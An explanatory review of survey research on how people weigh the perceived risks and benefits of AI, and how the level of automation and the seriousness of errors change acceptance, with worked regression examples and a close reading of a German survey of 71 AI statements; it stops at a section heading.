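# How people weigh the risks and benefits of AI, and how automation and criticality change the answer

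## What the studies measure

People judge an AI system partly by the harms they fear and partly by the benefits they expect. Researchers in psychology, political science and computer science have studied both since the early 2010s, mostly with surveys. They examine how people weigh the two to reach an overall judgment, and whether that weighing changes with the system's task and how much of the task it does alone.

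Take a robot vacuum cleaner and a car, each with and without a person in charge.

| | A person is in charge | No person is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum: an error leaves dirt behind | The owner steers it by remote control | It picks its own time and route |
| Car: an error can kill | The driver steers, and software gives warnings | Software drives, and the passengers do nothing |

Moving along a row changes the level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine decides and does without a person. Moving down a column changes criticality, which is how serious the consequences are if the system errs. The two can vary independently. A vacuum's errors have minor consequences even when it runs unattended, and a driver may make a crash at motorway speed less likely but doesn't make it less serious. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the interplay of risks,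 expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, used these two machines in an experiment with British and Gulf Arab respondents. The respondents read vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation in which researchers change selected details from one version to the next. Each person judged two of the four versions, chosen at random.

### Risk, benefit and acceptance

Perceived risk is how much harm a person expects from an AI system, as stated on a rating scale. It can differ from the measured danger. For example, people may give a driverless car a high risk rating even if it has a better crash record than human drivers. Perceived benefit is how much good a person expects, for themselves or for society. Psychologists call both constructs, meaning abstract things that researchers can measure only through particular indicators or questions, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues explain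 in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025).

The wording of the questions affects what the studies measure. Rahman and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, on a six-point scale, with the statement "I am concerned about potential risks associated with this AI technology." In Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to rate many statements about AI on a scale from "low-risk" to "high-risk". The first question measures worry and the second measures how risky people judge something to be, so a calm person could easily report little concern about something they rate as high-risk. For benefit, the British and Gulf respondents rated whether the system would bring positive changes "both personally and for society", which is hard to answer for someone who expects society to gain but expects nothing for themselves.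 The distinction between personal and social effects may hardly matter for risk. Brauner and colleagues collected separate ratings of personal risk and harm to society, found that the two rose and fell together almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), and dropped the ratings of harm to society from their analysis.

Acceptance is the loosest of the three terms. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. They reserve "acceptance" for a willingness to use AI. That definition fits a chatbot well but fits poorly for software that helps decide whether a prisoner goes free, since the prisoner does not use it in any ordinary sense. Brauner (2024), in *Mapping acceptance*, makes the same point about nuclear power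 stations, which people judge without operating them. In the broad sense, acceptance is any favourable response to an AI use, whether approval, willingness to use it or actual use. A further measure, preferred AI involvement, is the share of a task that a respondent would give to AI, from none to all of it.

These measures can give different results even when the same people answer on the same day. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,488 Swiss adults in July and August 2023 about seven decisions, ranging from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners. Respondents first rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. Averaged over the seven, 52% of the answers were "rather not" or "not at all" acceptable. Respondents also picked the best way to make each decision, and only 26% of those answers were for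 a person deciding without AI. Another 41% were for a person deciding with advice from AI, 26% for AI deciding under human supervision, and 7% for AI deciding alone.

Most Swiss respondents rejected AI when the acceptability question had it making the decision, but nearly three quarters wanted it involved when the other question allowed it to advise. Many people evidently want AI to advise but not to decide.

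Willingness to use AI also differs from actual use. Much research on new products follows the technology acceptance model, which uses a person's intention to use a product as a proxy for later use. Dreksler and colleagues caution that thoughts, feelings and behaviour are distinct components of an attitude, and that none translates directly into another. Trust is distinct from both willingness to use and use, and Baumann and colleagues treat it as something that may lead to acceptance. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. As IT-Online reported, 66% already used AI intentionally and with some regularity, and 46% were willing to trust it. For example, an employee who doesn't trust a chatbot may still use it every day because the employer bought it, and check every line it produces.

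An MIT Sloan article on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, reports that people favoured AI over humans more readily when researchers recorded attitudes than when they recorded behaviour. This suggests that people do not always do more with AI than their stated attitudes imply, and approval does not seem to lead to use at any fixed rate.

### Levels of automation

"With a person in charge" and "without" are the ends of a long scale. The version that most researchers cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, who adapted an older scale by Sheridan and Verplank. In paraphrase, its ten steps are:

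1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own programming calls for it.
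10. It decides and does everything, and takes no notice of the person.

The large change comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, a person has to act before anything happens. From step 6 on, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it, and at later steps a person can no longer stop it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In a remote-controlled vacuum, the acting is largely automatic because a motor sucks up the dirt, but the owner does all the looking and choosing. With hospital software that reads scans, the analysis can be highly automated while a doctor makes every decision and carries it out. Survey respondents who are told only that "AI is used" in a hospital must guess which functions the researcher has in mind and how automated they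 are.

Most studies of public opinion use far fewer than ten steps. The four Swiss answer options correspond roughly to step 1 (only a person), step 4 (AI advises), steps 5 and 6 (AI decides, a person checks and can intervene) and steps 7 and above (AI alone). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the car industry's own scale, which runs from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full driving automation).

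### Criticality

Rahman and colleagues told respondents that high criticality "implies serious consequences from AI errors" and that low criticality means manageable consequences. This definition covers only the severity of those consequences, and it is easy to confuse with three related ideas.

Criticality, or how serious the consequences of an error would be, is separate from the probability of error. A phone's spelling correction makes mistakes daily and causes brief embarrassment, while an aircraft's autopilot almost never fails but can kill hundreds when it does. The everyday idea of danger combines probability and severity. Criticality is also separate from moral content. Calculating the load on a bridge is highly critical but poses no moral dilemma, whereas whether a chatbot should tell a white lie about a haircut is a moral question with very little at stake. Reversibility is separate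 as well, since an appeal can undo the serious damage of a wrongly refused mortgage, while the loss of a deleted holiday photo is permanent but minor for most people.

In real uses of AI, grave errors also tend to be hard to reverse and morally fraught. An error in one of the seven Swiss decisions, whether to discontinue a patient's therapy, could be all three. If people approve of AI less there than in fake-news detection, severity may be the reason, but the comparison cannot separate it from the other factors. To isolate criticality, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only the consequences of an error.

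### Putting a number on the weighing

The simplest account of how people combine the two expectations is a sum:

judgement = constant + (benefit weight × benefit) + (risk weight × risk)

The risk weight is normally negative, because judgements get worse as expected harm rises. Researchers estimate the constant and the weights by linear regression, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the equation's squared errors. In an invented example, four people rate one AI system on scales from 0 to 10.

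| Person | Benefit | Risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Cleo | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dan | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A regression gives judgement = 4 + (0.75 × benefit) + (−0.5 × risk). The weight of benefit is 0.75, meaning that if two people see the same risk but one sees one more point of benefit, that person will on average judge the system 0.75 points better.

Explained variance is the share of the differences between people's judgements that the equation accounts for. Guessing the average judgement, 5, for everybody misses by 0, 2, 3 and 1 points, and the squares of those misses add up to 14. The equation predicts 4.5, 7.5, 2.5 and 5.5, which misses each judgement by half a point, and the squares of those misses add up to 1. The equation therefore accounts for 13/14 of the variance, or 93%.

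Because studies use different scales, researchers usually restate weights in standard deviations, a measure of spread. The example's weights then become 0.80 for benefit and −0.53 for risk. Brauner and colleagues found similar weights among 1,100 German respondents, 0.71 for benefit and −0.50 for risk, and their regression explained 96.4% of the variance. Each data point in that regression was the average of about 230 people's ratings of one of 71 statements about AI. Averaging removes most of the differences between respondents, so the equation is unlikely to predict one person's opinion nearly as accurately.

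Any survey of many AI uses, including the German study, produces a table of ratings that, as Brauner explains, researchers can analyze in two ways. They can average over people to compare the uses, which gives an application-level result, or average over uses to compare the people, which gives a person-level result. These results can differ. Suppose everyone considers robot surgery both riskier and more useful than computer-written jokes. Risk and benefit then rise together across applications. But if anxious people see more risk and less benefit than relaxed people in both surgery and jokes, risk and benefit move in opposite directions across people.

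The ratings of the four invented people also show an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Ada and Ben both see little risk. Ben sees 4 more points of benefit than Ada and judges the system 2 points better, or half a point for each point of benefit. Cleo and Dan both see a lot of risk, and between them the same 4-point difference in benefit goes with a judgement 4 points better, or a full point for each point of benefit. Benefit therefore counts twice as much when risk is high, which also means that risk lowers the judgement less when benefit is high. Researchers account for this by adding a third term to the equation, benefit multiplied by risk, with its own weight (here +0.125). They often subtract the average from each rating first, as Rahman and colleagues did, because otherwise the weight for benefit alone would describe a hypothetical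 person who sees zero risk.

With the extra term, the equation fits all four people perfectly, but four adjustable numbers will fit any four judgements in a table built like this one. Distinguishing an interaction from noise takes many more respondents than estimating the weight of a single factor.

A weight is also only a pattern in people's answers. Someone who already dislikes driverless cars may rate the risk higher and the benefit lower to match. This is one possible explanation for the inverse relationship, the finding that people tend to see less benefit in things they judge riskier.

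### Three ways in which the answer could change

Suppose the average judgement drops from 5 to 3.5 when a machine takes over a task from a person, or when errors have worse consequences. The equation allows quite different explanations for the drop. Before the change, someone who rates both benefit and risk at 4 and uses the weights above has a judgement of 4 + 3 − 2 = 5.

Perceived risk may have risen. An increase from 4 to 7 lowers the judgement to 3.5. Or perceived benefit may have fallen, and a drop from 4 to 2 has the same result. In both cases the person's estimates have changed, but not how they weigh them. The remaining possibility is that the estimates are the same and the person weighs them differently. If benefit counts for half as much as before, the judgement is again 3.5.

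Researchers cannot tell these apart if they record only approval. They also need ratings of risk and benefit at each level of automation or criticality, so they can test whether the weights differ between levels. This is a test for an interaction between a rating and the level, such as between perceived risk and criticality. That interaction is easy to confuse with the one between risk and benefit in the invented example, but a study can find either one without the other.

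The constant can also change. Some people may object to a machine deciding whether to release a prisoner even if they believe it is safe and useful, perhaps because they think a person should hear the prisoner's case. This objection would lower the constant, and therefore the judgement, without changing either rating or either weight.

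## Theories of how people weigh risk against benefit

Theories of risk perception differ on whether people who turn against a technology have come to expect more harm from it, expect less benefit, or combine the two differently. Researchers developed most of these theories before modern AI, to explain reactions to nuclear power, pesticides and car travel, so their predictions for automation and criticality have to be inferred.

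### Voluntary risk

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk society will tolerate for a given benefit. He used records of accidental deaths rather than asking people, because he assumed that society had already reached an acceptable balance through trial, error and correction. He found that people tolerate more risk when the benefit is greater. For about the same benefit, he estimated that they tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they cannot avoid, such as electricity generation.

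On this account, the level of automation matters less than who chose it. A driverless car runs the same software whether the person at risk is its buyer or a pedestrian in front of it, but only the buyer has accepted the risks. Higher criticality would require more benefit to compensate for the risk, especially for the pedestrian.

The weak point is the assumption that people consented to the risks they tolerated in the past. They may never have heard of a risk, or may have had no alternative, and death records don't show whether they consented.

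### Dread, the unknown and loss of control

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their approach, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings, became known as the psychometric paradigm.

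In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 American adults and almost the same procedure. One group judged only the benefits to society and the other only the risk of dying. Participants ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. Everyone then decided whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would need to be or how many times riskier it could be. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether personal skill can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap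 is to be fatal.

Ratings on the nine scales were highly correlated. Factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many ratings, reduced the scales to two factors. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Dread risk covers hazards that are catastrophic, often fatal and instinctively frightening. Together, the two factors accounted for 80% of the variance in the 1978 ratings and 84% in 2013.

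Loss of control, the characteristic closest to automation, has moved from the unknown-risk factor to the dread factor. A loading shows how closely a scale follows a factor, from −1 to 1. In 1978, controllability had a loading of −0.83 on unknown risk and only −0.24 on dread. In 2013, the loadings were −0.34 and −0.88, so people now tended to dread the hazards they felt unable to control. Slovic's own later work, including a much-cited 1987 review, had already put lack of control under dread. Both samples were too small for a formal comparison, but most researchers place lack of control under dread.

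The control scale measured only whether people could avoid death or serious injury by their own skill or diligence. A driver gives up this control by handing the steering to software, but an airline passenger never had it, whether a pilot or a computer flies the plane. In 2013, respondents rated motor vehicles 4.41 out of 7 for control and 2.56 for dread, and commercial aviation 2.68 for control and 4.49 for dread. The theory therefore implies that automation will raise dread mainly when a machine takes over from the person at risk, and less when it replaces a stranger's judgement.

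Criticality closely matches the scale for how likely a mishap is to be fatal. That scale loaded 0.91 on dread in 1978 and 0.67 in 2013, and people rated the more dreaded hazards as riskier.

In 2013, a higher score on the unknown factor went with lower perceived risk, contrary to the common assumption that unfamiliar technologies seem riskier. Handguns and smoking, for example, are familiar and ranked near the top for risk. Dread also differs from perceived risk, since motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and commercial aviation 34. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one regression, greater controllability predicted higher perceived risk, the opposite of what the dread factor suggests. But with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, such weights are unstable, so any one of them is weak evidence.

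In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and technologies, including newer worries such as fake news. Two factors, dread and unknown risk, appeared in the average ratings but had only modest support in individuals' ratings, so they describe how hazards differ better than they describe how any one person thinks.

### One feeling behind two ratings

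The riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. In reality, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, because society tends to ban or abandon things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that survive are mostly useful. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, linked this inverse relationship in people's ratings to their overall evaluation of the thing they were rating. People who liked it saw little risk and much benefit.

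The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit depends partly on whether the same people rate both. Fox-Glassman and Weber had different people rate risk and benefit and found practically no correlation across their 30 items. Sokolowska and Rey had everyone rate both and found a very strong inverse relationship. This fits the idea that the link forms within a single mind, but doesn't prove it, because Fox-Glassman and Weber's American raters were also told to ignore benefits when rating risks and risks when rating benefits.

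Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people rate both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a quick good-or-bad feeling about it, which psychologists call affect. The feeling serves as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because consulting it is much easier than working out accident rates and economic gains.

If that is right, information about benefit alone should change perceived risk by changing how people feel. The researchers tested this on a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each one, and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the benefits were high or low, or that the risks were high or low, without mentioning the other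 attribute. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no case for its benefits.

Individual reactions were less consistent. The texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

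Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The average changes in the rating that the text had left alone were:

| Text | Rating that the text left alone | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
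| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four changes fit the theory, but learning that a technology has little benefit did not make it seem riskier. The text describing low benefit had also failed for two of the three technologies in Oregon. News about risk may stir stronger feelings than news about a lack of benefit, or people may know that dangerous technologies are seldom allowed unless they are useful.

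The other test used time pressure, because hurried people were expected to rely more on feelings. Finucane's team asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, timed by a clock on the screen. For each student, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. It averaged −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the unhurried group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. For alcoholic drinks alone, the correlation across students was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but one small student sample can't establish how large the effect is.

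If one feeling drives people's ratings of both risk and benefit, they may not be weighing one against the other. Suppose the feeling also determines their overall judgement. A regression would still give benefit and risk each a weight, but the weights would show only how closely each rating follows the feeling, not that people had compared the two.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this. A correlation of −0.45 means that one rating accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Noise in single ratings hides some of the overlap, but if a feeling fully determined both ratings, less of the variation should be left unexplained. Neither information experiment measured feelings about the technologies, and Efendic and colleagues note that a less emotional process could produce the same results, for example if people take "risky" to mean "bad". The experiments do establish that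 the two ratings are not independent inputs.

In a study of criticality, describing a system's errors as more serious should raise perceived risk and also lower perceived benefit, even if the system is just as useful. Automation should do the same if people dislike the idea of a machine in charge, but it should lower perceived risk and raise perceived benefit if they find the idea appealing.

### Trust when knowledge is short

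Most people cannot inspect a power station or a medical algorithm. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich argued in 2000 that people therefore use trust as a substitute for knowledge. When the authorities in charge seem competent, they argued, people infer that the risk is small and the benefit real. In their study of 90 students and 25 hazards, trust was associated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit only for hazards the students felt they knew little about.

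Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, tried in 2022 to reproduce the finding that trust in the authorities is more strongly linked to perceived risk when people feel they know little about a hazard. The 1,070 participants, mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States, rated 33 hazards, none of them AI. Trust again went with lower perceived risk (standardised weight −0.16). But the link was slightly weaker where people felt they knew little (−0.15) than where they felt they knew a lot (−0.18), the reverse of the original pattern. Trust seems to guide judgements of risk, but lack of knowledge does not seem to be the reason.

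The same data suggest there may be another reason, which is that people who can't protect themselves from a hazard depend on those who can. Trust had a weight of −0.13 among people who felt they had little personal control over a hazard and −0.10 among those who felt they had more. This result is tentative, because the gap is small and Pauer and colleagues had not specified the analysis in advance.

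The theory is still useful for thinking about automation, because each step up the automation scale takes control from someone. As automation increases, trust in the company or regulator behind a system should matter more, and opinion should divide more sharply between people who have that trust and people who don't. The theory has no clear implication for criticality. It also treats trust mainly as a way of reducing perceived risk, whereas *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) found that people in China with a generally trusting stance towards automation saw both more benefit and more risk in AI.

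### Usefulness and ease of use

Researchers who study new products usually take a different approach, such as the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s for office software. The model explains a person's intention to use a system by two beliefs: how much they think it would help them do their work (perceived usefulness) and how little effort they expect it to take (perceived ease of use). Ease also affects intention indirectly, because a system that takes less effort seems more useful. A later, broader model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, includes similar versions of both beliefs and adds social influence and practical support, such as training.

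Neither model has a term for harm. Ding and colleagues point out that the models' designers did not have uncertain, opaque and potentially harmful systems in mind. Usefulness can reflect some worry about harm, because a doctor who expects software to miss tumours won't find it very useful. But it doesn't capture harm that falls on someone else. Software that wrongly rejects loan applicants may still be useful to the bank and easy to use.

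Taken literally, the model implies that automation raises acceptance as long as the system still does the job, because a fully automated system requires no effort from the user. The model implies nothing about criticality.

Later researchers have added perceived risk and trust to the model, or replaced it. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) replaced it. The study used a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans to predict acceptance of driverless cars from perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust, knowledge and the image of AI-based robots. Respondents were also asked to consider driverless cars as if they were taxi drivers. Perceived risk, knowledge and image helped to predict acceptance. How strongly perceived benefit predicted it depended on respondents' answers to the taxi scenario. The weight of a factor can therefore vary with a person's position,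 which a model with one fixed weight for everybody would not capture.

### Trade-off or veto

The theories so far mostly assume that benefit can make up for risk. The standard formula that Fox-Glassman and Weber give has the same form as the regression equation, and its weight on risk is the person's own aversion to risk. However large that weight is, some amount of benefit is always enough to offset the risk.

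There is less direct evidence for such a bargain than its popularity suggests. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from the more beneficial items, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups of raters. In 2013 there was no such relationship. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, and a benefit score of only 26, yet on average respondents thought their current risk was about acceptable. Those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles, with a benefit score of 60, to be nearly eight times safer. The sample was small, but respondents were not simply exchanging risk for benefit. They may have been thinking about what regulation could achieve, or about rights.

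A veto is an objection that no benefit can outweigh. Someone who believes that only a person may decide whether a prisoner goes free will refuse to let a machine decide, however accurate it is or however much it saves. A lower constant in the regression equation is weaker, because it only raises the benefit people need before they accept the machine. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in experiments that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, but this aversion could be either a veto or a lower constant.

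Averages hide the difference between a trade-off and a veto, which no benefit can overcome. If 40 people in 100 refuse a machine judge whatever the benefit, and the other 60 each accept it once the benefit is big enough for them, approval rises from 0 to 60% as the benefit grows and then stops. Researchers who test only the range where approval is still rising will find an ordinary positive weight for benefit and report a trade-off. To detect a veto, they have to offer very large benefits and check whether particular individuals ever accept.

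Where people draw the line on AI probably depends on why they object to it. If they object because a human being should hear the case, they would do so when the machine decides rather than advises, and as much for a school detention as for a prison sentence, so criticality would hardly matter. But fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people store information, suggests another source of objection. As Ding and colleagues summarise it, people who work with exact probabilities may accept a small chance of harm for a large gain, while those who keep only the gist tend towards all-or-nothing judgements that favour safety. One such gist is "somebody could die", which applies only when criticality is high.

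### High risk and high benefit together

Many people think AI is both very useful and very dangerous, which should not happen if both judgments come from a single good-or-bad feeling, as the affect heuristic proposes. Ding and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which people rate AI high on both. Air travel also rated high on both among the Australian students, averaging 6.10 out of 7 for benefit in the unhurried group and 6.02 for risk in the hurried group.

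The reply is that a correlation has nothing to do with how high the ratings are. It shows only whether the items above a person's average on one scale tend to be below it on the other. Suppose someone rates six uses of AI on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Use 1 | Use 2 | Use 3 | Use 4 | Use 5 | Use 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Benefit | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

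Every use scores high on both risk and benefit, and the correlation between the two is −0.33, the same as the average among the unhurried students. Mixed views can therefore coexist with a modest inverse relationship. But they do count against the strong version of the theory, in which feeling alone determines both ratings. Something else, presumably what people know or have heard about AI, must be raising both ratings while feeling moves them in opposite directions.

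### What each theory predicts

| Theory | When automation rises | When criticality rises |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk | Acceptance falls mainly among people who did not choose the system | More benefit is needed, above all for those people |
| Psychometric paradigm | Dread and perceived risk rise if the person at risk loses control | Dread and perceived risk rise |
| Affect heuristic | Perceived risk and benefit move in opposite directions, depending on how a machine in charge feels | Perceived risk rises and perceived benefit falls |
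| Trust as a guide | Trust in those responsible counts for more if people lose control | No clear prediction |
| Technology acceptance model | Acceptance rises if the system saves effort and still works | No prediction |
| Trade-off | Acceptance follows the change in perceived risk and benefit | Acceptance falls, but enough benefit restores it |
| Veto | Some people refuse once the machine decides, whatever the benefit | Refusals increase only if grave harm is the reason for them |

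## Surveys that rate many uses of AI

Uses of AI are easiest to compare when similar people rate all of them on the same scales. Separate studies, like those that Biały and colleagues reviewed, are a poor substitute because differences in approval between them may come from the wording or the respondents rather than the use.

### The German survey

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, such as "carries out medical diagnoses", "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity". An online panel recruited 1,354 people to match the German population in age, gender, social status and region. The researchers removed people who did not finish, failed an attention check or rushed, which left 1,100. Participants answered in early 2023, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

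Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 statements and answered five questions about each: how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how harmful it was for society, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall if it came true. Brauner and colleagues call this last rating value and use it to measure acceptance. Every scale had six points with no neutral midpoint, and the researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100.

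Half the respondents finished in under 9.8 minutes. Each respondent answered five questions about each of 15 statements, so a typical respondent spent less than eight seconds on each of the 75 ratings. That is not much more than the 5.2 seconds that Finucane's team gave students under time pressure. Brauner and colleagues accept that they measured quick impressions rather than careful judgements.

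Those impressions were mostly unfavourable. Ratings averaged +34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value. Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average value, the highest being "improves our health" (+23.8). Only three were rated on the safe side of the risk scale: AI being humorous, making art that sells, and keeping elderly people company in conversation.

The results are gloomy partly because the list includes negative statements such as "is misused by criminals" and "divides society". The averages for individual statements, and the pattern across them, are more informative than the overall average.

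### What risk and benefit explain

The regression across the 71 statements, which explained 96.4% of the variance in value, gave perceived risk a weight of −0.504 and perceived benefit a weight of +0.710. With a constant of 1.4, these weights reproduce most of the published averages to within a few points:

| In 10 years, AI ... | Risk | Benefit | Value | Value from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
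| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| is humorous | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 | −1.0 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 | −17.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 | −44.3 |
| decides about our death | 50.5 | −43.2 | −51.4 | −54.7 |
| is misused by criminals | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 | −52.2 |

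Two of these rows show the effect of benefit's larger weight. Respondents rated an AI beyond human control as riskier than one that decides about our death, but less bad overall. Its risk rating is 6.7 points higher, which lowers the equation's result by 3.4 points. But its benefit rating is 19.4 points less negative, which raises the result by 13.8 points.

The weights show how many points value changes for each one-point change in the risk or benefit rating. In standard deviations, the weights calculated from the published correlations are about −0.45 for risk and 0.67 for benefit, so benefit outweighs risk by a similar margin whichever units are used.

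Expected likelihood had almost no correlation with value (0.05), and Brauner and colleagues left it out of the regression. It could have added very little, because risk and benefit left less than 4% of the variance unexplained. They also tested an interaction between risk and benefit, to see whether benefit counts for more when risk is high. Its weight was 0.138 with a standard error of 0.134, too uncertain to establish an effect.

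The two medical statements bear most directly on automation. In one, AI makes the diagnosis, and in the other it also decides on the treatment. Value is 31.1 points lower for the second statement, and the equation, using the same weights and constant for both, predicts a drop of 31.4. People apparently liked the second use less because they saw more risk in it (25 points more) and less benefit (26.5 points less), and there is no sign that they weighed risk and benefit differently for the two uses. However, this is only one pair, and a wrong treatment may do more harm than a wrong diagnosis, so criticality may have changed along with automation.

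The other ratings are less consistent. Respondents disliked AI deciding on loans (−32.9), on hiring and firing (−45.5) and in politics (−50.2), and they liked AI as a helper with their own tasks (+17.6). But they were mildly positive about AI determining the construction and infrastructure of cities (+7.7), which sounds highly automated. Few of the statements specify whether a person checks the AI's work. A Swiss survey of 17 tasks avoided this ambiguity by asking how much of each task AI should do.

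When Brauner and colleagues asked what the main focus of AI governance should be, 45.3% of respondents chose human control and supervision, followed by transparency at 13.0%. So concern about who is in charge is common, although the statements were not designed to isolate it.

### Why the fit is so close

A fit of 96.4% is extraordinary for research on attitudes, and some of it probably comes from the way the survey works.

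"Useful" is close in meaning to "positive", whereas "low-risk" is narrower. Across the statements, benefit and value had a correlation of 0.90. The large weight of benefit may therefore reflect the overlap between "useful" and "positive" as well as the importance of what people expect to gain. Respondents also gave both answers on the same kind of scale, moments apart, about the same short phrase, so a person in a bad mood or a hurry may have marked the same side of every scale.

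The wording of many statements also suggests how to rate them. Respondents can hardly call "improves our health" useless or "divides society" good, so they can answer consistently without weighing anything. The choice of statements can also affect the inverse relationship between risk and benefit, which was a correlation of −0.52 in this survey. Suppose risk and benefit are unrelated across all conceivable uses of AI, but researchers leave out uses that are both harmless and pointless because nobody finds them interesting. The remaining low-risk uses will then mostly be beneficial, and an inverse relationship will appear in the data. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Brauner and colleagues list it among the limits of their survey.

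The strangest result is that respondents gave "destroys humanity" an average value of −43.4, slightly better than the value they gave to AI deciding on hiring, promotions and terminations. They also rated the hiring item as riskier, at 58.0 against 42.3. They may have discounted the risk of extinction because they thought it unlikely, but that would not explain the value ratings, because the value question told them to assume that the development would come true. It is hard to believe that the German respondents really preferred extinction to AI making personnel decisions, so many of them probably gave a general reaction to AI without thinking through the particular outcome. That is a serious problem for using this list to study criticality, because the worst consequence imaginable barely stood out.

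### Averages and individuals

The 96.4% figure applies only to averages, which hide most of the disagreement between people. Single ratings of value had a standard deviation of 57.8 points, so two people could easily rate the same statement at opposite ends of the scale. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with about 230 people per statement, chance moves each average by only about 4 points. That is small compared with the range of the 71 averages, which runs from −66 to +24.

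The person-level regression compares the 1,100 people by their average ratings. Benefit had almost the same weight as before (0.703), but risk had a smaller one (−0.361), and together they accounted for 82% of the variance in value. People who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). At both levels, value rose with benefit and fell with risk, as expected, and benefit had the larger weight.

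The 82% figure describes personal scores that each average 15 answers, so it doesn't measure how well anybody can predict one person's opinion of one use. Someone who happened to draw statements about warfare, surveillance and crime will also look more pessimistic than someone who drew medicine and elderly care. Because Brauner and colleagues used plain averages for each person, some of the apparent differences between people come from the statements they received.

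It is much harder to explain why one person sees more risk or benefit than another. Older respondents saw more risk and less benefit, while people who felt ready to work with AI saw less risk and more benefit. But age, gender and two measures of readiness together accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in perceived risk and 9.7% in perceived benefit. The regression relates opinions about AI to one another and mostly doesn't explain where they come from.

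### Experts and the public

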